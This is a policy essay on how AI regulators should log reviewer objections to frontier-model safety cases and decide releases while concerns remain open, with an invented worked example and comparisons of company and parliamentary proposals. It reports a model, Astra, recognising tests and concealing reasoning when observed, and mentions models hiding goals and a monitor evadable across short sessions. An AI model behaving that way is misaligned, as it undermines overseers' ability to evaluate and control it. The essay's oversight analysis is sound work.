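The lead reviewer would sign the report and take responsibility for its completeness. In the process the DeepMind reviewers describe, the lead is the team's most experienced member, who sorts through everyone's first impressions and assigns the work by expertise. This is a sensible way to run a review, but it lets one person drop a colleague's doubt before anybody has investigated it.

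Team members with more experience of AI and safety assurance were better at spotting problems on a first reading, which is a reason to trust a senior lead. But when the team combined everyone's observations, it found that many of its later concerns were already visible in the first notes. A lead who listened only to the most experienced people could lose some of those concerns.

The US nuclear regulator has formal procedures for employees who disagree with it, but a team of six needs something simpler. Each member's first notes would stay in the record. Before the report went out, each member would confirm that it contained every concern they still held, or add their own entry. The lead could reply to a dissenting entry but couldn't delete it.

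The regulator would know who had dissented, but the public version would give only the number of dissenters and their expertise. Names would be withheld because few organisations review frontier models, and a dissenter may hope to work with the same developer again. The developer might still guess who dissented because the review team is so small, which is another reason to give reviewers legal protection.

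Team members may also sense that something is wrong without being able to identify it. Barrett and colleagues treat a decision-maker's "felt unease" as a way of discovering defeaters, and they leave space for it in their Personal Understanding Statement. A review team could let a member note their unease and give them, say, a week to turn it into a specific objection. Until then it shouldn't count as an unresolved concern, because under Assurance 2.0 a single specific doubt can leave the top-level claim unsupported, and a vague feeling shouldn't be enough to do that.

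The developer should have to answer every serious objection in writing, by a set date and in the company's name. The DeepMind reviewers want each organisation to act as author of its safety case, within a culture that accepts challenge without blame. A reply signed by a single engineer would push responsibility onto someone who probably can't delay a launch. If the company doesn't reply, the record should show that.

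A developer can also reply by showing that the objection is wrong. Under Assurance 2.0, it does this with a second defeater aimed at the reviewer's. If the second defeater succeeds, the objection no longer affects the argument. According to a summary of the method from SRI, the research institute that hosts Rushby's work, the refuted objection can stay in the safety case as commentary. This saves time when a later reviewer has the same doubt. The summary also mentions a "sentencing statement", which may justify the decision to deploy. That would be a natural place for the decision-maker to list the open concerns and explain why they chose to deploy despite them.

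### What the record should contain

Most of the contents of a good record can already be found in nuclear regulation, medicine or recent proposals for AI, but no single source combines them. In the table, "synthesis" marks a suggestion that extends these practices but doesn't appear in this form in any of the named sources.

| Field | What goes in it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number and model version | A permanent reference number, and the hash of the version under review | ONR numbers its issues; Tang proposes the hash |
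| Claim attacked | The exact words, and their place in the argument | The DeepMind reviewers marked defeaters on a diagram of the case; quoting the exact words is synthesis |
| Reason | Why the reviewer doubts the claim, the inference or the evidence | Gohar and colleagues' criteria for recording defeaters |
| Source | The expertise of whoever raised it, and whether colleagues agree | Gohar and colleagues; the US nuclear regulator's dissent procedures |
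| Severity grade | The current grade, earlier grades, and the reason for any change | METR's grades; requiring the full history is synthesis |
| Evidence that would settle it | A test, a document or a repair, or "none known" | FDA letters recommend fixes where possible; making this compulsory is synthesis |
| Developer's reply | The company's full answer, or the fact that it gave none | Gohar and colleagues; the US nuclear regulator's written responses |
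| Status | Open, awaiting verification, closed, or accepted as a residual doubt | The US nuclear regulator's "confirmatory items"; SRI for the choice between refuting and accepting |
| Owner | The named person who has to get the work done | Adapted from Feakins and colleagues' "risk owner"; separating this job from accepting the risk is synthesis |
| Deadline | A date, or the step that has to wait | ONR's plans for resolving GDA issues |
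| Who accepted the remaining risk | A name, their reasons, and anything relevant they didn't understand | Feakins and colleagues' "risk owner"; Barrett and colleagues' register |
| Withheld material | What is missing from the public version, why, and whether it matters | METR's review of redactions; the DeepMind reviewers on controlled disclosure |
| Conditions for reopening | Changes that would make the answer out of date | The DeepMind reviewers want these for a whole safety case; setting them for each entry is synthesis |

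The exact wording of a claim can decide whether an objection succeeds. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that its model "could not" cause severe harm, but in the abstract of the same paper it called the model "almost certainly incapable" of this. A reviewer who found one very unlikely route to severe harm would have refuted the claim in the diagram but not the one in the abstract. If the entry quotes the claim, both sides will be arguing about the same sentence.

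Conditions for reopening matter more for AI than for most products because developers change their models so often. DeepMind meant its case to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but the reviewers criticised this scope as informal and not tied to anything measurable. They suggest reassessing a case after a model update, a jump in capability, a change in how people use the system or a newly reported threat. The conditions for reopening a single objection can be much narrower. If the answer to an objection depends on one safeguard, any change to that safeguard should reopen the entry.

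If reviewers list their objections as separate entries, a reader who goes through them one at a time may not notice when several moderate ones are together fatal to the safety case. The DeepMind reviewers wrote that the central problem with the company's tests was a combination of factors rather than any single weak evaluation, so they brought their doubts about the tests together in a counter-case.

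They took the idea of counter-cases from "Review and Challenge", a 2020 guide by Bloomfield and two colleagues. It belongs to the guidance for Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a widely used way of setting out safety cases. The UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), has published guidance on reviewing and challenging a safety case, according to Adelard's *CPNI publishes new security-informed safety page*. NPSA says in *Security-informed safety* that a safety case is incomplete if it doesn't consider security. Challenging a safety case is therefore an established part of this method, and a regulator wouldn't have to invent it for AI.

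Counter-cases take time to write, so a regulator shouldn't demand one for every review. It could ask for one when a reviewer thinks the open entries are more serious together than their separate grades suggest. The counter-case would refer to the entries by number, and the developer would have to answer the combined argument as well as its parts.

### A worked entry

The following example, including the company's test results, is invented, but it is based on a real gap in a review. DeepMind's paper didn't define which tools its model would have, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety claim covered only the model or also the software around it.

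A developer wants to release a model in a chat product with a tool that lets the model run the code it writes. In its safety case, the developer claims that the model, as users will have it, can exploit fewer than one in five software flaws of a certain kind. As evidence, it reports that the model exploited two flaws in 40 test tasks. But the testers gave the model no code tool, so it had to write each attack without trying it out. A team of five reviews the case and lists this difference as concern 12.

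| Day | What happens | Severity grade | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | In their first view, the reviewers list "tools that run code" as something to check | None yet | Not yet an entry |
| 5 | They read the safety case and object that the tests left out the code tool | Critical | Open |
| 8 | The developer replies that tools barely helped its previous model | Critical | Open |
| 13 | The developer repeats the tests with the tool, and the model solves 11 of the 40 tasks | Critical | Open; the reviewers were right |
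| 20 | The developer adds a monitor and repeats the tests, and the model solves three | Significant | Awaiting verification |
| 23 | The reviewers check the records and the model version | Minor | Closed, with a residual doubt and one dissent |

The reviewers accept the score of two in 40 but doubt that it supports the claim, so their objection is an undercutting defeater. A model that can run its code can see why an attack failed and try again, so its real success rate might be several times higher. The reviewers grade the objection critical because the conclusion depends on this score.

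The reviewers state that repeating the same 40 tasks with the code tool would resolve the concern. They agree a pass mark with the developer before anyone runs the tests. If the model's true success rate were exactly at the limit of one in five, it would solve three or fewer of the 40 tasks about 3% of the time, and four or fewer about 8% of the time. The two sides want less than a 5% chance of passing a model that is at the limit, so they set the pass mark at three or fewer solved tasks. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and typical of the flaws in the claim. A pass mark chosen after the results would be much less useful, because the developer could argue for whatever number the model had achieved.

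The developer first replies that its previous model solved only one more task with tools than without. The reviewers aren't persuaded, because the new model may be much better at learning from failed attempts. The repeat test confirms their concern, with 11 successes in 40 (27.5%), well above the developer's own limit.

The developer has to change the product, because better wording can't fix this problem. The developer's head of product security, named in the record as the entry's owner, has until day 21 to find a fix. The developer adds a monitor that ends a session when the model repeatedly runs code resembling an attack. With the monitor in place, the model solves three tasks. Before closing the entry, the reviewers read the full test records and confirm that the hash of the tested version matches that of the version the developer intends to release.

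They also notice that a user might evade the monitor by spreading an attack over many short sessions, so that no single session looks suspicious. The developer tries this on the eight tasks that the monitor had stopped, and every attempt fails. Some doubt remains, because a patient attacker would have more time than the testers did. The reviewers consider the risk minor, and the developer's chief executive accepts it in writing. The entry will reopen if the developer changes the model, the code tool or the monitor.

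One of the five reviewers disagrees with closing the entry. The 40 tasks all use flaws that researchers have already published, and she thinks the results may not carry over to flaws that nobody has found yet. The lead replies that the developer's claim covers only known flaws. She answers that the claim is then too narrow to support the top-level claim. That objection becomes concern 19, with its own grade.

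The public entry for concern 12 could be this short: "This concern is closed. It was first graded critical and is now graded minor. The developer tested the model's hacking ability without a tool that users will have. With the tool, the model exceeded the developer's limit. The developer added a safeguard, and the model passed a repeat test. One of five reviewers dissents; see concern 19. A minor risk remains, and the regulator has the details." The entry leaves out the trick of using many short sessions because it is the only detail an attacker could use.

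## What should happen if a concern is still open when the developer wants to release?

In the invented review of the chat product, the developer fixed the problem behind concern 12 in time. Suppose instead that its monitor failed, the model still solves 11 of the 40 hacking tasks with the code tool, the reviewers still grade the concern critical, and the launch is tomorrow. Someone has to decide what to do about the objection, but legislators can settle much of this in advance by specifying who has to prove what and what happens if one side does nothing.

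### Five options

No AI law sets out the following terms, so the table gives one workable version of each option.

| Option | Who has to prove what | If the developer doesn't respond | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal until the developer answers the concern | The developer, that its answer is good enough | The refusal stands | Yes, but the model stays unreleased in the meantime |
| Conditional release | The developer, that the limits contain the risk while the concern is open | No release | Yes, against a particular limit, which applies until the appeal ends |
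| Release with the objection and a reply published | The reviewer, who has to persuade the public that the concern is serious | The objection appears with a note that the developer gave no reply | Only over wording and redactions |
| Referral to a higher authority | The developer, unless the authority openly accepts the risk | The authority decides without the developer's side | Only over procedure, because the referral is already a second look |
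| Withdrawal after a missed condition | The developer, that it met the condition on time | Permission lapses on the due date | Yes, once the model is offline |

Refusing release is how the FDA treats new drugs, and it follows from the presumption that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. It works well when someone knows what evidence would resolve the concern, as with the chat product, whose developer knows exactly which test it has to pass. But if the concern is that the model may be hiding its goals, no known test would settle it, and refusal could become an indefinite ban on the most capable models. Such a ban might be the right policy, but it is too large a decision to base on one concern in a review.

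Regulators have the strongest case for refusing a release when nobody can undo it, as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap.

With conditional release, the developer has less to prove. For instance, it could launch the chat product without the code tool. The model solved only two of the 40 tasks without the tool, so the existing evidence roughly fits the narrower product. The developer could add the tool when it has a monitor that works. Limiting access helps much less if the model might be hiding its goals, because the model could still sabotage work inside the company that built it.

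Publishing the objection and the reply leaves the release decision with the developer. This is reasonable when the people at risk can protect themselves, as a company building on the model might by adding its own checks. It is a poor approach when the harm would fall on third parties, such as a hospital that attackers break into with the model's help, because the hospital did not choose the model and may not know it exists.

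Sometimes both sides accept the same facts but still disagree about how much risk the benefits justify. A minister or a senior panel has a better claim to decide that than a team of testers. But they also know less about the model and hear more from lobbyists, so the regulator should send them a narrow question, with each side's estimate of the risk and of what would be lost by waiting. If they accept the risk, they should have to sign a statement of their reasons.

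A regulator can enforce a condition of release only if it can withdraw permission. If permission lapses automatically, the developer has to prove that it has met the condition to get permission back. Otherwise, the regulator has to build a case against a product that millions of people may already depend on, which gets harder the longer the product is in use. A sudden shutdown can also hurt users, so the regulator could require the developer to keep an earlier, accepted version ready as a replacement.

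### What OpenAI, Anthropic and British MPs want

Under OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, the developer would decide whether to release a model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend safeguards, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and how it responded to them. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews each provision in a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026).

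That is the option of publishing the objection and a reply, and the duty to respond goes beyond anything in current state laws. OpenAI stops there because it doesn't want "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan takes this seriously, since a government office that can veto a company's product is a kind of censor. She thinks disclosure combined with liability would work for most of the framework, but she objects to relying on it for catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterward doesn't undo the harm. Hatheway put the general point more bluntly in May, writing that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight.

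By September OpenAI sounded more urgent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He still pointed to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law. He also wrote that OpenAI would itself slow or stop development when continuing posed an unacceptable risk.

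A promise like that doesn't cover the most likely kind of open concern, which is that nobody can tell how large the risk is. For example, Rodriguez (2026) says in the podcast essay *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its model Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. About half the time, Astra had recognised that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, but the testers still had doubts at launch, and OpenAI was free to overrule them.

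Anthropic gave a different answer eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Its Advanced AI Framework, as Khan describes it, proposed testing modelled on the US aviation regulator and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Amodei extended the idea in November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants a government body or a government-approved third party to test and audit frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow clear procedures to stop its public release, as well as its training or internal use. They could also stop a model that had reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

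These two powers put the burden of proof in different places. To use the first, the authorities have to conclude that the risk is unacceptable. To use the second, they only need to find that the developer hasn't met a standard. Neither power might cover an objection that nobody can resolve, because nobody has shown that the risk is unacceptable and there may be no standard on the subject. A legislator who likes Amodei's principles would still have to add a rule for cases where the authorities can't tell whether the risk is acceptable.

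It is also unclear whether the assessments would be any good. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring them but doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He has the same worry about tests and audits, and wants Anthropic to explain how they would get "teeth". The power to block a release provides some enforcement, as long as somebody defines what counts as failing.

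The British MPs come closest to describing an open concern when they write that the UK's voluntary system doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The ten gaps they list include the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they want a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could require independent verification, delay or prohibit a deployment, suspend a service, and pause high-risk training and testing.

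This proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer most clearly of the three, since the developer of a designated high-risk system would have to substantiate its safety claims. It also divides the work sensibly, with ministers deciding what risks society should accept, the Institute supplying the technical evidence and the regulator enforcing the result. The Institute's testers could keep working closely with the companies without also having to punish them.

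The power would be limited because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a model off its own market but couldn't stop a training run in Texas. The government also hasn't committed to such a power. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists the prime minister's four aims for an international agreement. One is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, but none is to let anyone halt a release.

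### An illustration: who decides can settle the outcome

In an invented example, a model might cause $10 billion in harm. Delaying its release by a month would cost $50 million, and the developer could use the month to run a test that would avert 80% of the expected harm. The reviewer puts the chance of harm at 1% and the developer puts it at 0.01%.

The reviewer therefore expects a loss of $100 million from an immediate release, and the test would save $80 million of it. That is worth a $50 million delay. The developer expects a loss of $1 million, of which the test would save $800,000, so for the developer the delay is a waste of money. Both have done the sums correctly. The test pays for itself only if the chance of harm is above 0.625%, because

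$50 million / (0.8 × $10 billion) = 0.00625

The release is delayed if the reviewer decides, but goes ahead if the developer does. A regulator who tries to be fair by averaging their two estimates gets 0.505%, and will also let the release go ahead.

A limited release could change the answer. Suppose the developer gives a small group of customers access while the test runs. This costs $20 million in lost sales and averts 70% of the expected harm, slightly less than a full delay would avert, because something might go wrong during the month. The table shows the cost of waiting plus the harm that each person still expects.

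| Choice | Reviewer (1%) | Midpoint (0.505%) | Developer (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $100 million | $50.5 million | $1 million |
| Wait a month and test | $70 million | $60.1 million | $50.2 million |
| Limited release while testing | $50 million | $35.2 million | $20.3 million |

The reviewer now prefers the limited release to a full delay, and so does the regulator at the midpoint. The developer would still rather launch today. This is a decent argument for conditional release, although it depends on the 70% figure. The limited release would lose its advantage if limiting access barely reduced the danger.

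Even a developer who agreed with the reviewer might not wait for the test. Suppose courts would make it pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion, because the company couldn't afford more or the victims couldn't prove their case. At a 1% chance of harm, the test would save the developer $8 million in expected damages but cost it $50 million, so persuading the developer isn't always enough. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside regulation, and thezvi quotes him with approval. Both think that liability can't ensure safety alone, and this example supports their view.

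Real cases are harder because nobody can defend a figure like 0.01% for a kind of accident that has never happened, and some harms don't have a sensible price. The test also prevents no harm unless somebody acts on a bad result. But these difficulties make the rule on burden of proof more important, because the decision-makers will be choosing between guesses. If the developer has to justify its figure and can't, the regulator shouldn't use it.

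### Deadlines when models last for weeks

Reviewers need a deadline, or they could block a model by never finishing, but it is hard to decide what should happen when they miss it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could deploy "without penalty" if the federal centre ran out of time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware. Khan points out that the requirement would then constrain developers least when the centre was busiest.

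The regulator could often be busy. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the US counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the Institute's. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied funding of around $100 million, but she thinks the real shortage would be of experts, whom AI companies pay far more. In July, the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

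Automatic permission also rewards developers for answering questions slowly or overloading reviewers with documents, because the release goes ahead when the reviewers run out of time. With automatic refusal, officials could hold back a company they disliked without ever giving a reason. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would work better with two additions. The time limit should pause while reviewers wait for the developer to answer, and when the extension runs out, the case should go to the higher authority with a list of what nobody has examined.

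An extension should also come with a plan for using the time. In the illustration, the extra month is worth $80 million to the reviewer because it allows time for a specific test. If the reviewers spent the month on something that averted only 40% of the harm, it would be worth $40 million, less than the delay costs.

Models now follow each other quickly. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 just under seven weeks later, on 9 November. METR's May review took about that long. The later models belong to different product lines from Opus, so they didn't simply replace it, but a reviewer could easily finish work on a model just as customers move to the next.

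Reviewers can't repeat the whole review for every new version. The MPs want a new assessment only when a system's capabilities, safeguards or use have changed materially, and OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs one. A developer could get around such a threshold with a series of updates, each too small to trigger an assessment. The regulator should measure change from the last reviewed version rather than the last released one. An objection that carries over to the next version should keep its original deadline.

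Reviewers could also gain time by starting well before the launch. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants developers to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, with an agency able to extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Reviewers could use that time, but the wait restricts only research, so on its own it wouldn't stop the company from selling the model immediately.

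Developers will say that any delay helps their rivals. Among American companies this is partly true, and Rodriguez thinks it is why none of them wants to slow down first. A law that applied to all of them would remove much of the problem, though a company whose review finished early would still gain a few weeks. China is the more common worry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American ones. If American companies held their models back for testing, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the real gap would probably stay about the same. The estimate is rough, and spies can steal from an unreleased model, but it suggests that American companies could delay a release by a month without losing much of their lead.

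### Appeals that finish in time

An appeal that takes a year is useless to a company whose model will be out of date in three months. A regulator could instead appoint a small panel of people who didn't work on the original decision, and have it rule within about ten working days. The panel would consider whether the regulator had followed its procedures and whether it had misread the evidence. New evidence would go back to the reviewers, so that the panel doesn't become a second, less careful review.

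The refusal has to stand during the appeal. If the developer could release the model in the meantime, it would have little reason to resolve the appeal quickly, and the panel would be deciding about a model that was already widely used.

If the regulator approves a release over a critical objection, the lead reviewer should be able to ask the same panel to review the approval before the launch, with a delay of perhaps five working days. Otherwise only developers could appeal, and a regulator that wanted to avoid disputes would tend to approve releases. The MPs think firms, the public and Parliament are all entitled to know "with what right of challenge" somebody sets the limits, which suggests they don't see this as a right for companies alone.

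### Would any of this stop a dangerous release?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, thinks it probably wouldn't. He is criticizing a strict version of refusal, in which a company has to argue convincingly that its model won't cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

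Westover's main argument starts from the premise that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated documents, and there will be enormous pressure to keep going. He expects auditors to say yes when the evidence is unclear and everyone wants them to, so companies will carry on as dangerously as before with "a stamp of approval". He adds that regulators with no clear standard could easily favour some companies over others.

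Much of the record supports him. Researchers at the UK institute share his view of the science. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research even though it thought the written case was inadequate, and the Nimrod's safety case was approved with many hazards still open.

The best reply to Westover's argument is that immature science doesn't lead to approval by itself. If the developer has to prove its case and nobody knows how, the regulator should refuse approval. His argument therefore depends on pressure strong enough to make officials ignore their own rule. He also lists, as a lesser worry, that such a system might pause AI for too long, which is what would happen if officials held firm. So his argument is partly a reason to write refusal into law as the default, so that a nervous official can point to it. This reply is limited because officials also decide what counts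 as "convincing", and they can lower that standard without changing the law.

OpenAI overruled its testers on Astra, but they had no power to stop the company, so the case shows only what happens under voluntary review. The FDA does refuse drugs that companies badly want to sell, which suggests that a regulator can withstand commercial pressure. But the FDA has an accepted way to test drugs, and Westover argues that pressure and ignorance are dangerous together. Nobody has yet tried giving AI safety reviewers a real veto. There is also pressure to restrict AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

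Reviewers can find faults even without a mature science, as METR did by asking Anthropic persistent questions. This shows that review improves arguments, but no published review has stopped a release. A regulator could make its approvals less misleading by publishing the open concerns with every one, so that people don't mistake permission to release a system for a finding that it is safe.

Westover has another objection that would hold even if the science were perfect. He imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that used only this box to decide when to stop could still have its methods stolen by a hostile state, and might be unable to stop quickly once the danger was close. He is right, but his objection is only a reason not to rely on release decisions to control the whole pace of AI. A regulator could accept it and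 still refuse to let the chat product launch with concern 12 open. Amodei and the MPs also want powers over training and internal use, which would deal with some of the problem.

Proposals that let a bad test result halt a company could strengthen its incentive to avoid the tests most likely to produce one, and to keep its models for internal use. The public would then know less about what the models can do. A regulator would have to require particular tests, including of models in internal use, so that a developer couldn't avoid a halt by skipping them.

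Westover's own plan starts with blunt limits on using AI to do AI research. One version would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for this work. Another would bar models made after January 2026, and a third would cut the computing power companies use for AI research, perhaps to zero or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Companies would use the time to protect themselves against hostile states and work on alignment, while researchers developed a proper science of risk assessment. He would then seek an international ban on building more powerful AI until that science exists. If this failed, he would have the US sabotage China's AI efforts to gain time.

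The limits on research have an advantage over case-by-case review. Companies would lobby against them once, in public, while legislators were writing the law, and afterwards nobody would have to judge whether a particular model was safe. The limits would still require someone to decide what counts as AI research. Anthropic's 14-day trial already exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is safety and which is capabilities. A six-month limit would cause the same dispute, with far more money at stake.

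The limits also barely restrict public release. Under a six-month rule, the developer of the chat product couldn't use its new model to build the next one until the following spring or summer, but it could immediately sell the model to the public with the code tool included.
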